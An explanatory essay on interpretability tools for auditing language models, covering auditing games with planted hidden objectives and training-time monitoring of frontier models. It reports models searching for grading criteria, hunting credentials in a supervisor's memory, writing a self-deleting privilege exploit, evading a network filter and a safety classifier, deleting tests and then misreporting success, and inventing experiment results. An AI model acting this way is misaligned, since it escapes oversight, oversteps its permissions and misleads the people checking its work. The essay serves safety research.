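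He attributes most of what still looks like polysemanticity to neurons that start with one meaning and expand to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A rater who saw only the first and last would call them unrelated. Under superposition, by contrast, things can share a neuron without having anything in common, as long as they rarely occur together.

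In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through only some of its blocks of neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those blocks raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote descriptions of individual neurons by running experiments on them. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, and an agent could write text that activated it more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens. The second result is more impressive because a description as broad as "stop" can pass the first test.

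These sparsity figures come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, LessWrong, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss in 23 open models and measured how many neurons each needed per token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. At 21.5%, a model with 100 layers and activations of 10,000 dimensions, which has about 4 million neurons, would need 860,000 per token, too many to read through even if each neuron were clear on its own.

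Far fewer neurons may be enough to explain one answer. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as dictionary features, and used them to trace circuits. Shone and Dunlap addressed the objection that facts seem to be scattered over many neurons. They found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that those neurons mostly represent related concepts. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once about 1% of the time or less.

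In their second study, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text but steered a model about as well as trained methods did. This fits the idea that a neuron is easier to understand from what it adds to the residual stream than from what activates it. They also used neurons to examine models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous hacking knowledge, and found that most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

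### Is superposition wrong?

Even if Cammarata is right about neurons and each has exactly one function, activations in the residual stream could still be in superposition. Each neuron adds its own direction to the residual stream, and 4 million directions cannot all be at right angles in 10,000 dimensions. Unless huge numbers of neurons add nearly the same direction, the residual stream has to hold overlapping concepts.

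In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) predicts that a model near full capacity will compress concepts into overlapping directions in the residual stream, where space is limited, but not in its neurons. She thinks superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. She also cites a decomposition of a model's MLP layers that found fewer working parts than neurons.

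On this view, the dispute is largely about whether to study neurons or the residual stream. The 2023 dictionary for a one-layer model decomposed neurons, and Cammarata's evidence counts directly against needing a dictionary there. Most later dictionaries, including the ones for Claude 3 Sonnet, decompose the residual stream, where the original reason for using a dictionary still holds. His stronger claim, that researchers can study neurons and skip the residual stream, needs more evidence. Attention can also copy information from an earlier token into an activation even if no neuron at that token put it there.

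### The four instruments compared

None of the four needs texts that people have labelled with a concept, which a probe does. Features and neurons do need somebody to write a description of each one afterwards. The computation figures below are for reading one layer of the same imaginary model, assuming a dictionary of a million features and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens:

| | Dictionary features | Verbalizer | Jacobian lens | Neurons |
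|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Fixed by training | Open | Single tokens | Fixed by the model |
| Descriptions to write | One per feature | None | None | One per neuron |
| Added computation per token | About 8% of running the model | About 500 times running the model | About 1% | None |
| Typical errors | Absorbed or missing concepts, wrong labels | Invented details | No entry for longer names or for much automatic processing | Very long lists, rare concepts spread over several neurons |
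| Link to a mechanism | Through approximate graphs | None | Average effect on the output | Through the model's own weights |

A verbalizer's main strength and main weakness both come from its open vocabulary. It can state that the model represents the user as a native Russian speaker, which a dictionary could convey only as a few separate features. But a verbalizer is a full language model that can draw its own inferences from an activation, and nobody can tell which part of the activation led to which sentence. A dictionary's encoder is one multiplication and a threshold, so it is much less able to add content that isn't in the activation, and the dictionary's errors come mostly from the labels given to its features.

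The four instruments are also not fully independent of one another. Shone and Dunlap chose their neurons partly by what the Jacobian lens showed about the neurons' outputs. Language models write the labels for features and neurons, and a language model wrote the summaries used to prepare the verbalizer. If language models all tend to describe activations by their obvious topic, the labels and the verbalizer will tend to agree on that topic.

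Three of the four also treat concepts as directions, at least when researchers steer with them. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single direction that steers a model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. He also trained two directions that each steer towards one task but, added together, steer towards an unrelated third task. A direction therefore need not have one meaning at every strength, which is a reason to test an intervention at the strengths that occur naturally. But Hewitt's directions were trained to behave this way, so they don't show that ordinary features do.

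### Keep the dictionary or replace it?

The case for replacing dictionaries is strongest for reading transcripts. In an update on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers report that studying transcripts through features is still unwieldy after they tried several workarounds. Feature labels can also mislead. In a separate experiment published there, researchers assembled ten groups of features with similar descriptions, and only one feature in each group steered the model's answer. The lens gives a short list of words without a trained dictionary, and a verbalizer gives sentences. Verbalizers have also helped an auditing agent uncover a planted objective where dictionaries did not. Neurons are also the same for everyone who studies a model, whereas dictionaries differ from one training run to the next.

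One argument for keeping dictionaries is that they can cover a lot of text with a tolerable amount of compute. A company can run a dictionary over every token of a long transcript and count how often a feature is active across thousands of transcripts, which is impractical with a verbalizer. The lens takes even less compute, but it leaves out most of what an activation contains, some of which could matter for safety. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention that a model with an implanted backdoor may be unable to state its trigger even though other methods can detect it. They are unsure whether a verbalizer would find such a trigger, and a lens may well miss it because it is made of words the model is ready to say.

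Replacing features with a lens or a verbalizer seems reasonable for a first look at a puzzling transcript, since either will usually suggest an explanation sooner than a list of features. The case for replacement is weaker when researchers need to test that explanation. The explanation of the rigged sum became credible when features and an attribution graph supported it, and without a dictionary the researchers would have needed another way to trace the answer. Neurons may provide one, since they come with the model and connect through its actual weights. Until somebody shows that neurons can be used this way for long transcripts from large models, dropping dictionaries would remove one of the few practical ways to check a verbalizer's explanations for invented content.

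## Models trained to hide something

When a reading suggests that a model has a hidden aim, there is usually no way to check. In an auditing game, researchers can check because they train the model to pursue a particular aim and conceal it. They then give the model to investigators who don't know the aim, and compare the investigators' conclusions with the truth. This tests whether a reading helps anyone reach a correct conclusion about the model, whereas tests on labelled text only check whether a feature tracks a concept.

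### A model that flatters its scorer

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes the best-known game, which used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The planted objective concerned reward models, which are separate models that score a chatbot's answers during training in imitation of human judgement. A chatbot could learn to exploit its reward model's mistakes. The researchers invented 52 such mistakes, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate, even one for an omelette.

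The first stage of training used documents written by a language model to teach Haiku that reward models have these biases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explain that the documents were about a made-up University of Oxford paper, and that some of the biases were harmful, such as one against advising users to see a doctor. The second stage taught Haiku to exploit 47 of the 52 biases.

The researchers did not train the model to exploit the other five biases, so that they could test whether it had acquired an objective or just 47 habits. The biases are linked only by the claim that reward models favour them, so a model with only the habits would not be expected to exploit the other five. The trained model did exploit biases it had not been trained to exploit. At first it readily admitted that it wanted high scores, so the researchers trained it never to admit this, partly by teaching it that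 reward models penalize such admissions.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been made. Only three of them could search a representative sample of its training data. After a period of open-ended investigation, each team was told about one of the 52 behaviors and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviors with the same cause.

The three teams with training data succeeded and the fourth failed. If data access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a one in four chance it would be the team without data, so the result alone is weak evidence that access helped. The successful teams' methods are better evidence, because they found the few documents about reward-model biases in that data and could then read the list of biases or ask the model for everything it had learned about them.

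Questioning the model also produced clues. It rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When auditors wrote the start of its answer as private notes on what to leave out, it sometimes continued by writing that it should not mention reward models. Auditors also had the model write the user's messages as well as its own. It had been trained to keep the secret only in the assistant's role, and in the user's role it eventually wrote a question directly about the cause of its behavior.

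### What the features added

On the fastest team, one researcher finished in 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors", searched through the active features, and found one that was most active on training documents about reward-model biases. Anthropic at first thought this method had extracted a secret from the model.

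In a control experiment, semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query, found the same documents equally well from the same sentence. This makes the feature's result less impressive. Both the sentence and the documents are about AI systems behaving in unintended ways, so the feature may have been active just because of the prompt's topic.

The omelette is a better case for features. Searching the training data with a chocolate omelette recipe finds other recipes. But while the model wrote the recipe, features for reward-model biases were active alongside those for cooking. There is nothing about reward models in the recipe, so its topic can't explain why those features were active. Switching them on and off showed that they caused the model's odd use of chocolate. The researchers also linked the concept of reward-model biases to particular training documents.

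Even so, Anthropic concluded that the work did not show whether interpretability helps audits in practice. The teams that could search the data succeeded by finding a small set of documents that explained everything, and a real problem may have no such documents.

### The same game played by AI agents

A human team can play a game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) replaced the teams with AI agents, which can start fresh each time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agents in that work could win with a dictionary trained on text that included the planted documents, but failed when the dictionary's training text left them out.

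The measurements on Claude 3 Sonnet could not separate the effect of the dictionary's training text from the effect of the model's training text. Here the difference came from the dictionary's text. A company can train dictionaries on its own model's training data, but incriminating documents may be a tiny part of that data. To add more of them, an auditor would have to know which documents they were, and would then have little need for the dictionary.

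Fraser-Taliente and colleagues set up a harder version in 2026. They trained a dictionary and a natural language autoencoder (a verbalizer with its reconstructor) only on generic text, at the same layer, just before the middle of the model. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it had no knowledge of the published game. The auditor could always talk to the target, and the researchers varied which other tools it had.

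To win, a report had to establish that the model had learned about its biases as a known phenomenon, for instance by naming the Oxford study. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. The researchers found that earlier grading rules gave too little credit for evidence from a model's internals, so they added a rule for it. They then adjusted the grader until it matched their own verdicts on 22 reports, and used it unchanged for all runs.

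| Training data the agent could search | Effect of the verbalizer | Effect of the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| None | Wins in 12–15% of runs, against under 3% without it | No reliable gain |
| First-stage data only, including the planted documents | No gain, since search alone did well | No reliable gain |
| All of it | More wins | No reliable gain |

The percentages come from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the verbalizer over the answer, and found descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias. The dictionary had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias in general, so an agent using it could see the habits but not what connected them.

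The comparison favors the verbalizer, which began as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained what the target had learned from the planted documents. The dictionary was trained only on generic text. A company auditing its own model could also start from a copy, so this advantage would be available in practice. But it makes it hard to tell how much of the verbalizer's answer came from the activation and how much came from its own weights.

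A 12% success rate is also more useful than it sounds, because agents can repeat an audit. Ten runs would include at least one success about 72% of the time, compared with at most 26% at a 3% rate. But someone auditing a real model would then have ten conflicting reports and no grader who knew the answer.

Such an auditor would also have to choose a layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. Verbalizers trained at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned specific biases but not reward models.

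Agents that could search only the first-stage data did better than agents that used either tool. They also did better than agents that could search all the data, because agents with full access tended to assume that the problem had started in later training and searched mostly there.

### Fourteen behaviors in fifty-six models

A single planted objective can't show which tools work in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviors in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests, and praise reserved for Anthropic researchers. They planted each behavior by training on either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess. One taught the model to imitate answers that didn't reveal the behavior, and the other, which worked better, also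 penalized the original confessions. Combining the training methods gave four versions of each behavior, for a total of 56 models.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It wrote up to 25,000 tokens while examining a target, then made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right. With chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best addition was a helper model that wrote many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the chat format. This raised the success rate to 58.0% without using the target's internals. Dictionaries helped little on any type of model.

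Sparse-autoencoder features did make a large difference in one case. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation whenever specific legislation came up. On one of these models, the investigator found the behavior in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 when it also had the features. Those for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about policy. With each of three other tools, it found the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

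In another case, the model had been trained to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The dictionary's features included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator didn't follow up on it and asked general questions about puzzles and coding instead. Sheshadri and colleagues call this failure to use a tool's evidence the tool-to-agent gap, and suggest that it may narrow as agents improve. Haiku 4.5 is a weak investigator by current standards, so a stronger model might get more from the same features.

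The experiment also tested a limited use of a dictionary. The features came from 50 generic prompts at one layer. The dictionary was a public one, released a year earlier for the ordinary Llama model, so it could not have learned anything from the planted documents. A behavior that appears only in discussions of legislation may also leave no sign in the features from a generic prompt. In the omelette case, by contrast, the researchers read the features while the model was misbehaving.

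How the researchers trained a behavior into a model affected the success rate as much as the choice of tool did. On models trained on documents and with the weaker training against confession, the five tools that use a model's internals had an average success rate of 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. With the stronger training against confession, they did 3 to 4 points worse than chat alone. On the hardest models, which had also learned from demonstrations, nine of the twelve tools lowered the success rate and none raised it by more than 2.1 points. A tool tested on only one kind of model could therefore look good or useless depending on which kind the researchers chose.

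### Finding something that isn't there

The investigator gets ten guesses per run, with no penalty if nine are wrong. In a real audit, false accusations waste time and make people ignore the true ones, so an auditing game should also include models with nothing to hide.

In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Haiku 4.5 as an auditor on targets whose instructions contained a hidden behavior. When they rewarded it for concerning findings or for naming the behavior, it learned to fabricate alarming results or to state conclusions it had not established. Training worked better when a judge compared two investigations of the same target and half the training used harmless targets. The resulting auditor scored 99.6% on avoiding false alarms and slightly outscored the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 on audit quality.

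Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's pre-deployment auditing procedure on five models. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. This is encouraging, but two harmless models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A procedure that wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would still clear both a quarter of the time. The researchers also had not trained the saboteurs in concealment, so they were much easier to detect than the models in AuditBench.

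### The trace that planting leaves

Planted objectives may be easier to find than ones that arise in ordinary training. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models with planted facts, preferences, secret words or bad advice. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the differences between their activations at the first five tokens.

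These averages often revealed the planted subject even though the texts were about other things, which suggests that training had also changed how the models processed unrelated text. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, the average difference corresponded to words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Amplifying the differences and adding them back made models write text resembling their training data. An agent with this information identified the general subject of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models, and specific details over 30 times as well.

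The trace probably appeared because all the training examples had something in common, so the model learned to represent it everywhere. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the trace, though it sometimes also weakened the planted behavior.

In their neuron-based audits of November 2026, Shone and Dunlap made a similar comparison between each neuron of a fine-tuned model and the same neuron in the original, looking for the ones behind a planted behavior. Their targets included models with backdoors, which misbehave only when a trigger appears, and models with emergent misalignment. They report that neurons help an auditor find hidden behaviors. They also built methods that work from the weights, so an auditor doesn't have to train a dictionary or choose text for it. But these audits need an earlier version of the model that lacks the behavior, and they are easiest when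 little else has changed. An objective that developed gradually over months of varied training would be harder to find, because many other things would have changed too.

Successes on planted models therefore count for somewhat less, and the dictionaries' poor results on AuditBench look worse if its targets were easier than natural ones. But planted targets could also be harder than natural ones for dictionaries. Hardly any text outside the planted documents mentions the fictional Oxford study, so a dictionary trained on generic text had almost no chance of learning a feature for it. An aim that arose in ordinary training might consist of common concepts, such as pleasing a grader or passing a test, for which the dictionary already has features.

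## Readings taken from frontier models in training and testing

Nobody deliberately trains a known aim into a commercial model, so a developer who reads its features has no right answer to check the readings against. Developers still want the readings, because training can change a model in ways that its answers don't reveal. Anthropic audited Claude Sonnet 4.5's internals before releasing the model in 2025, and believed this was the first such audit of a frontier language model. In one part of the audit, it looked for features that had become more active during training.

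### Features for fakery in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The researchers trained a dictionary on the middle layer of one snapshot, a copy of the model saved partway through training. They checked that reconstruction error and the number of active features stayed stable on other snapshots, because otherwise the dictionary might have caused any differences between snapshots. They then ran an early snapshot and the final model on the same texts and ranked features by how much their average strength had risen.

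Some of the texts were honeypots, invented scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, for instance by giving it a chance to delete evidence against itself. On the main honeypot set, a feature for "fake or suspicious content" rose most. It is active on false statements and made-up terms, and it makes words such as "fraud" more likely. It also ranked first on scenarios about sabotaging research, third on financial crime and fifth on blackmail. Features for fictional content, machine-generated text and writing about AI safety also reached the top ten on some sets. On ordinary documents, features hardly changed.

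For the main honeypot set, the researchers measured features only on the prompts. Sonnet 4.5 remarked in over 80% of these scenarios that it was being tested, so features measured on its answers might have just reflected those remarks.

The top-ten lists also include features for JavaScript code, fragments of words and the colons in data files. A language model labelled most of the features, but people rewrote the labels of those about fakery, so the clearest entries are also the ones people worked on most. A feature for fake content could also rise in a model that had become better at spotting phishing emails, so it is not quite the same as a feature for being tested. The main honeypots closely resembled training scenarios, so the model had also practised on that kind of text.

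To check whether the features predicted behavior, Anthropic sampled ten answers to each of 100 honeypot prompts from an earlier snapshot of the model. The final model mentioned the test too often to leave enough other answers to study. Among answers that did not mention a test, the features distinguished good behavior from bad only slightly better than chance. Steering against various test-related directions raised misbehavior in the final model from zero to at most 8 or 9%, while steering against random features caused none. Recognizing a test therefore seems to explain some, but not most, of the good behavior.

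As with OpenAI's persona features, how much a feature grows during training is a poor guide to its effect, so a high rank is mainly a reason to investigate the feature further.

### The monitoring pipeline for Claude Mythos Preview

The Sonnet 4.5 comparison used averages over sets of texts, which can hide a single bad episode. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, Anthropic used features to search for individual episodes in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores. It trained a single dictionary on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and sampled training transcripts from time to time. The pipeline flagged a transcript when a chosen feature's maximum reached the top 1% of a comparison set. Claude then filtered the flagged transcripts, and people reviewed the most worrying ones.

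A feature for "strategic manipulation" flagged one transcript in which the model searched the file system for information about how its task would be scored and eventually found the grading criteria. In another, the model decided it could not finish a web-browser task with its tools, so it opened the computer's application finder and used that to run commands directly. Features for stealthy investigation and bypassing security were active as it did so.

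In one case, a model had to delete some files, but a bug left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. A feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while it considered this. Emptying the files was a valid solution, and someone reading the transcript might well have approved it. Anthropic worried that rewarding it could teach the model to ignore restrictions that it represents as moral ones. The case for this worry depends heavily on the feature's label being accurate, since a feature for apologetic or regretful language might also have been active here.

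Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that the pipeline had uncovered, but it never used feature activity as a training signal. Penalizing a model for activating a deception feature could teach it to deceive without activating that feature, which would make the feature useless for monitoring deception.

### What a flag is worth

A pipeline that monitors many features will flag a lot of ordinary transcripts, even with each feature's threshold set at the 99th percentile. If 20 features vary independently, the chance that an ordinary transcript stays below all 20 thresholds is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so about 18% of ordinary transcripts get flagged. Real features tend to be active together, which lowers the share flagged. If all 20 always crossed their thresholds together, it would be 1%.

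To see how often a flag is right, suppose that one episode in 1,000 is bad and that the relevant feature flags 90% of the bad ones. In 100,000 transcripts we would then expect:

| | Bad episodes | Ordinary episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 99,900 |
| Flagged by the relevant feature | 90 | 999 |
| Flagged by at least one of 20 independent features | 92 | about 18,200 |

The relevant feature's flags are correct in 90 of 1,089 cases, or about 8%, compared with about 1 in 200 for flags from any of the 20 features. Reading the transcripts flagged by the relevant feature would still turn up bad episodes about 80 times as often as reading at random, so the feature is useful for deciding what to read.

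Claude's filtering has to remove most of the false alarms. If Claude discarded 95% of the ordinary transcripts flagged by the one feature and 10% of the bad ones, 50 ordinary and 81 bad transcripts would remain, so about 62% of the remaining flags would be correct. But if Claude judges mainly by the text, it will tend to discard bad episodes that look innocent, like the emptied files, and reading the model's internals is most valuable for those episodes.

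These detection rates are assumptions. Anthropic doesn't report how many bad episodes its features missed, and measuring that would require transcripts whose bad episodes had been identified some other way. The 1% false-alarm rate also holds only while training transcripts resemble the comparison set. If a feature's activation grows during training, as it did for the fakery features in Sonnet 4.5, many more ordinary transcripts will cross a fixed threshold.

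### Three coding sessions

Anthropic also read features in sessions where it already knew the model had done something wrong. The three sessions below took place in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, with early versions of Mythos Preview. Researchers used both the dictionary and a verbalizer.

In the first session, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model reported that it lacked the credentials, and the user replied that it had managed to do this before. The model then began looking for credentials in the program that supervised its session. A feature for security risks and data leaks became active when the model first inspected the program's internal state, and grew stronger as the model scanned the program's memory.

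Several scans failed with errors. After each failure, features for persisting after failure, fallback methods and changing approach were active. A feature that usually responds to phrases like "jackpot" strengthened when the model made some progress. The feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active on and off throughout, and peaked when the model proposed two low-level tools that can copy a running program's memory.

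The verbalizer also described the plan as "risky" and a "longshot". Anthropic concluded that the model represented its actions as unsafe, but found no clear evidence from either instrument that the model knew they were wrong. An experienced programmer could have called the search risky from the commands alone, but the features also show when each concept became active. Steering experiments on this session confirmed that the risky-code feature can affect whether the model searches.

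In the second session, the model needed to edit files that it had no permission to change. After a long search, it found that code inserted into a configuration file would run with privileges the model was not supposed to have. It described the idea in its output as "sneaky". As expected from the plan's content, features for backdoors, vulnerabilities and malware were active as the model wrote it.

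The model also made the exploit delete itself after running. According to a comment in the code, this would keep later file comparisons clean, which is a plausible technical reason. But a feature for concealed or deceptive actions was active as the model wrote the line that triggered the exploit, and one for strategic manipulation was active during the cleanup. The verbalizer described a "cleanup to avoid detection". Both the features and the verbalizer therefore pointed to a purpose that was missing from the comment. Still, programs that erase themselves are often malicious, and a model could associate such code with concealment even when it wrote the code for another reason.

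In the third session, the model had instructions not to read certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it ran an overly broad search that returned the answer. It submitted the leaked figure without disclosing the leak. It also widened its confidence interval, the range likely to contain the true value, reasoning in writing that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

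| What the model was doing | Active features | Verbalizer's description |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the search | None of concern | None reported |
| Seeing the answer | Cheating, privileged information, "point of no return" | It cannot undo having seen the answer |
| Explaining that it was an accident | Rationalizing theft, "just following orders" | Self-justification |
| Widening the interval | Avoiding suspicion, strategic manipulation | It must not look as if it knew the answer |

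The last row adds little, because the model had already written that it was trying not to look suspicious. The first row is more useful. Anthropic takes the lack of concerning features as a sign that the search was an accident. A missing feature is usually weak evidence, but features for cheating became active a little later in this session, so the dictionary could evidently detect something of the kind.

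The third row is harder to reconcile with the first. If the search was an accident, the model's explanation of it was true, yet Anthropic reads the features as a sign that the model saw its explanation as a somewhat dishonest excuse. The features might relate to the model's decision to use the answer afterwards, or they might respond to any text that sounds like an excuse, honest or not.

The two instruments did not always agree. In another session, a safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model accepted that the block was right, then left a gap in the script and wrote a comment telling the user to add the setting at launch. Features for evasion and secrecy were active on the comment, which mentioned neither, but the verbalizer described the model as treating the setting as something the task legitimately needed.

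Anthropic considers the two compatible, because a model can represent that it is getting around a check without representing this as wrong. That may be correct, but if the verbalizer's output would have counted as support for the features whether it described evasion or legitimacy, it was a weak test of them in this session.

### The limits of selected cases

All of these cases come from Anthropic, which built the model, trained the dictionary and chose which tokens and features to publish. It describes the pipeline's examples as a few of many. Since the model's weights are not public, outsiders cannot repeat the readings or look at the features missing from the published figures.

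The cases are good evidence that concerning features can be active during concerning behavior, but they do not show how often the same features are active when nothing is wrong. If the strategic-manipulation feature is active whenever a programmer's assistant removes temporary files, its activity during the exploit's cleanup is very weak evidence of manipulation. Because a relevant feature was active in every case, the cases also cannot show how often the model misbehaved without one.

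A fairer test would start with a random sample of transcripts, including many ordinary ones. One group of reviewers would see only the text and another would also see the features, and neither would know which transcripts had gone wrong. The difference between their scores would measure what the dictionary adds. The auditing games came close to this test for planted aims, and dictionaries did not do very well.

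### How often a model represents a test

Anthropic published rates of evaluation awareness as well as examples, but it obtained the rates with the verbalizer instead of the dictionary. The transcripts came from automated audits, in which another AI model plays the user and sets up situations that might provoke bad behavior. A judge model first removed scenarios that openly mentioned evaluation or monitoring. The verbalizer then described a single token in each turn, just before the model's answer, because the model often stores information about its upcoming answer there.

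The model showed no sign of evaluation awareness in 83.0% of turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4%, and awareness in 7.6%, usually without mentioning it. Awareness was especially common when the model faced shutdown, had great autonomy in a high-stakes situation, or discovered wrongdoing during a routine task. About 29% of conversations had unspoken awareness in at least one turn.

As a control, the researchers applied the same method to 465 internal coding transcripts. Seven of about 2,700 turns (roughly 0.3%) showed awareness of being tested, and the model never mentioned it. This suggests that the verbalizer does not detect test awareness indiscriminately. If all seven were false alarms, and false alarms were equally common in the audits, about one in 29 of the audit detections would be false.

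That second assumption is doubtful, because the audits involve crime, self-harm and threats to the model, while the control involves ordinary programming. Anthropic warns that false alarms could be more common in real high-stakes use. A good control would need real conversations with similar stakes, but Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 system card that it still had no reliable source of them.

The researchers also built a probe by comparing prompts that announce a test with matching prompts that don't. Its results were noisy and correlated only weakly with the verbalizer's. Anthropic was more confident about transcripts that both methods flagged, and published four of them. In one, a customer of a fictional credit union hints at suicide while asking about beneficiaries, and the model gently suggests a crisis line. The model treats the customer as a real person in its written reasoning, but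 the verbalizer's output described the model as being graded against a rubric.

Four such cases don't show much about how well the methods agree. The probe flagged the strongest 5% of its activations. If it flags 5% of turns and the verbalizer flags 7.6%, both would flag about four turns in every 1,000 by chance alone. To judge whether the shared cases are more trustworthy, we would need to know how far their number exceeded what chance would produce.

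### The grader that the features missed

Anthropic also reported a case where its dictionary failed. The model had to make five failing software tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted that test's file, reasoning that "removing a file is different" from modifying one. It then reported success without mentioning the deletion.

At about 10% of tokens, the verbalizer described the model as thinking about a grader, including worrying that it might lose marks for deleting tests. The model never mentioned a grader in its text. One dictionary feature, for knowingly breaking rules, was active during the deletion, and others indicated that the action might be illegal or harmful, but none represented being graded.

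Anthropic trusts the verbalizer here because its descriptions mentioned grading so often, and suspects that the dictionary was too small to have learned the right feature. However, the task's instructions mentioned a reward for passing tests, so the verbalizer could have inferred a grader from the context. Descriptions of neighboring tokens share that context, so repeated mentions of grading are not independent evidence. The researchers did not test whether a representation of a grader affected the deletion.

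A monitor that relied on grading features would have missed this awareness. It might still have detected the episode through the rule-breaking feature, which is one advantage of monitoring several related concepts, though doing so causes more false alarms.

In a second case, the model had to complete a task without macros, which are small programs that automate steps in a document. It used macros anyway and added an unused variable claiming that it had not. The verbalizer described this as a signal to possible checkers. The variable does nothing in the program, so its false claim is hard to explain unless something might read it, and here the text itself supports the verbalizer's account.

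### Probes and verbalizers take over

By June 2026, Anthropic no longer relied mainly on dictionary features. For Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, it trained probes for concepts such as dishonesty, cheating, emotions and evaluation awareness. It ran these probes on every transcript for most of the training after the initial stage, whereas the earlier pipeline had only sampled transcripts. A Claude-based investigator with a verbalizer then examined the most worrying transcripts. Using probes fits Google DeepMind's advice to choose simpler methods for concepts that people can specify in advance.

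In one audit, the model's instructions forbade direct internet access, and a filter blocked its first attempt to fetch a web page. The model wrote that it would only check whether the network was reachable, but its next command split the address into pieces that the filter would not recognize. The verbalizer described a trick to get past the filter when applied to those pieces. Unlike in the case of the emptied files, the command itself makes clear what the model was doing, so people can check the description against it.

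Some probes flagged things they were not designed to detect. A boredom probe flagged a transcript in which the model found the official solution in a project's history, copied from it, and presented its work without mentioning this. Boredom may have contributed to the shortcut. But when a company runs many probes over every transcript, some will flag bad episodes by chance, so one match is little reason to trust a boredom probe to detect cheating.

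Anthropic also measured grader awareness more systematically, on another version of Mythos 5. It sampled 50 tokens from each of many coding transcripts and had a judge model examine the verbalizer's descriptions. The judge separated transcripts in which the model only represented that a grader existed from those in which it considered how to exploit one. Exploitative awareness appeared almost only in training tasks that Anthropic had already classed as easier to game, and both kinds became more common in those tasks during training. Probes gave broadly similar results, and there was little grader awareness in internal use. Steering the model against grader awareness mainly reduced presentational habits, such as declaring that it had followed an instruction.

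The researchers also tried to measure grader awareness with dictionaries but could not. They suggest that the features may not exist or that their way of interpreting features may be inadequate. Both problems, they say, could arise because grader awareness combines several simpler concepts. For example, a reading might contain separate features for tests, scores and judges but none that means "someone will grade this answer". Training the dictionary on more relevant text might help.

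Newer tools have not settled how often models represent that they are being tested. Anthropic compared three measures for Mythos 5: a verbalizer, a set of probes, and the model's own estimate, when asked afterwards, of how likely it was that a conversation had been artificial. All three distinguished audits from real use and gave higher scores to more suspicious scenarios, but they were only weakly correlated across audit transcripts.

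The methods disagreed most on audits based on real coding sessions. The probes scored these about the same as actual use, while the verbalizer and the model's own estimates scored them clearly higher. The researchers suggest that evaluation awareness may have several aspects and each method measures a different one, or that some of the methods may be noisy or biased. A developer checking whether its tests are realistic could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which method it used.

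The system card for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, describes a narrower use of such readings. Anthropic had the investigator review transcripts, mostly from an early snapshot, that monitoring of the model's behavior had already flagged. In one, the model claimed that a new strategy for a computer game "wins decisively" in its runs, although it had no way to run code. The verbalizer described an invented account of an experiment. Anyone who noticed the missing tool could tell that the claim was false, but the reading also suggests that the model represented it as false while writing it.

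### Claude Fable 5.2

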